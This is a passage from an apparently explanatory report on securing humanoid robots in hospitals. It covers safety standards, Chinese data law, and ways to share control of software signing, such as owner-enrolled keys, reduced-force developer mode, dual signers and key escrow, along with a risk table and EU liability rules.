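Laws like these leave the technical detail to standards, and the standards for humanoids are incomplete. IEC 62443, a series on securing industrial control systems, divides equipment into zones and controls the connections between them. It suits a humanoid fairly well, since the policy computer, the balance computer and the hospital network could each be a zone. The series also separates the duties of the product's supplier, the company that installs it and the owner, which helps when all three can change the software.

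The new 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, includes security threats that could make a robot dangerous. It doesn't solve the problem that Ding and colleagues encountered in certifying a humanoid's safe stop. ISO 25785-1, still a draft, is meant for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Even when finished, it will be designed for factories, which differ from a hospital ward full of patients.

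Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity and standards.

Chinese law matters in this dispute mainly because of the G1's telemetry. Mayoral-Vilches argues that data on Chinese infrastructure falls under a cybersecurity law that could give the state access, but the paper presents no evidence that any authority obtained G1 data. The legal scholar Que Tianshu has proposed changing China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws to cover robots specifically, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025).

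### Sharing the decision

No single party has to approve everything, because a humanoid's software has layers with very different risks. Four compromises are worth considering.

With owner-enrolled keys, the robot accepts software signed by the maker or by a key that the owner has added. Many PCs already allow this for secure boot. The owner should have to press a button on the robot's body to add a key, so that an intruder on the network can't do it. Before accepting the key, the robot should erase its recordings and passwords, or a thief could add a key and then read them. The robot's start-up measurement would then include the new key, so a hospital's server could recognize a modified robot.

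A sensible division is to let the owner's key approve planners, policies and skills, while the motor firmware and safety filter still need the maker's signature. If the robot uses secure boot, the maker has to build in this division before sale. Laboratories that study balance would need wider rights and a support frame for the robot.

In a developer mode with reduced force, the owner can run any software, but the motor controllers limit speed and torque. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms carries 1.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and only 0.09 joules at a quarter of that speed. The limits must be in firmware that the owner's software can't change.

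A force limit works better for arms than for legs. If a 35-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops half a metre, it releases about 170 joules, however weak its arms are. Limiting the torque in its legs could even cause the fall. A force limit also doesn't stop custom software from recording patients.

With independent signers, a testing laboratory checks each release, and the robot installs it only if both the laboratory and the maker have signed it. This would have given someone outside Unitree a chance to question the Go1's remote-access service. If each signer independently misses 5% of harmful releases, only 0.25% get past both. But two signers who run similar tests will miss similar problems, and neither is likely to test with a red lanyard. The second signature also delays urgent fixes, so the rules need a faster route for emergencies.

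An independent signer could approve software without the maker's involvement, which would help repair companies and small developers. But the robot would accept software approved by any signer on its list, so one careless signer could let unsafe software through.

In key escrow, a trustee holds the maker's signing key and releases it if the maker fails. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but the warning doesn't provide updates. Producing them takes the source code, the build tools and people who understand them, so the trustee needs those as well as the key. The trustee also becomes another target for thieves, and a government could order it to hand over the key.

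It is safer for the maker to deposit an already signed update that lets each owner enrol a key. Anyone who stole the update would still have to press the button on each robot in person. The maker must deposit a new update with every release, because the robots may reject an old version.

| Arrangement | What can go wrong | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the maker signs | The maker loses its key, hides a service or stops sending updates | All owners of that model at once |
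| The owner adds a key | The owner approves harmful software | That owner and the people near that robot |
| Developer mode | Custom software makes the robot fall or spy | The developer and anyone nearby |
| The maker and a laboratory both sign | A fix arrives late | Owners waiting for the fix |
| A trustee holds the maker's key | A thief or a government obtains it | All owners of that model at once |
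| The state bars foreign models | Flawed older models stay on sale and better ones stay out | Buyers, and foreign makers who lose sales |

Patients and visitors share the physical risk under every arrangement in the table, and none requires their consent. Liability law can at least determine who compensates them if they are hurt. New EU rules, which member states must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make a maker liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. Someone who substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and puts it back into service can become liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that wants its own key should therefore ask its insurer about the robot first.
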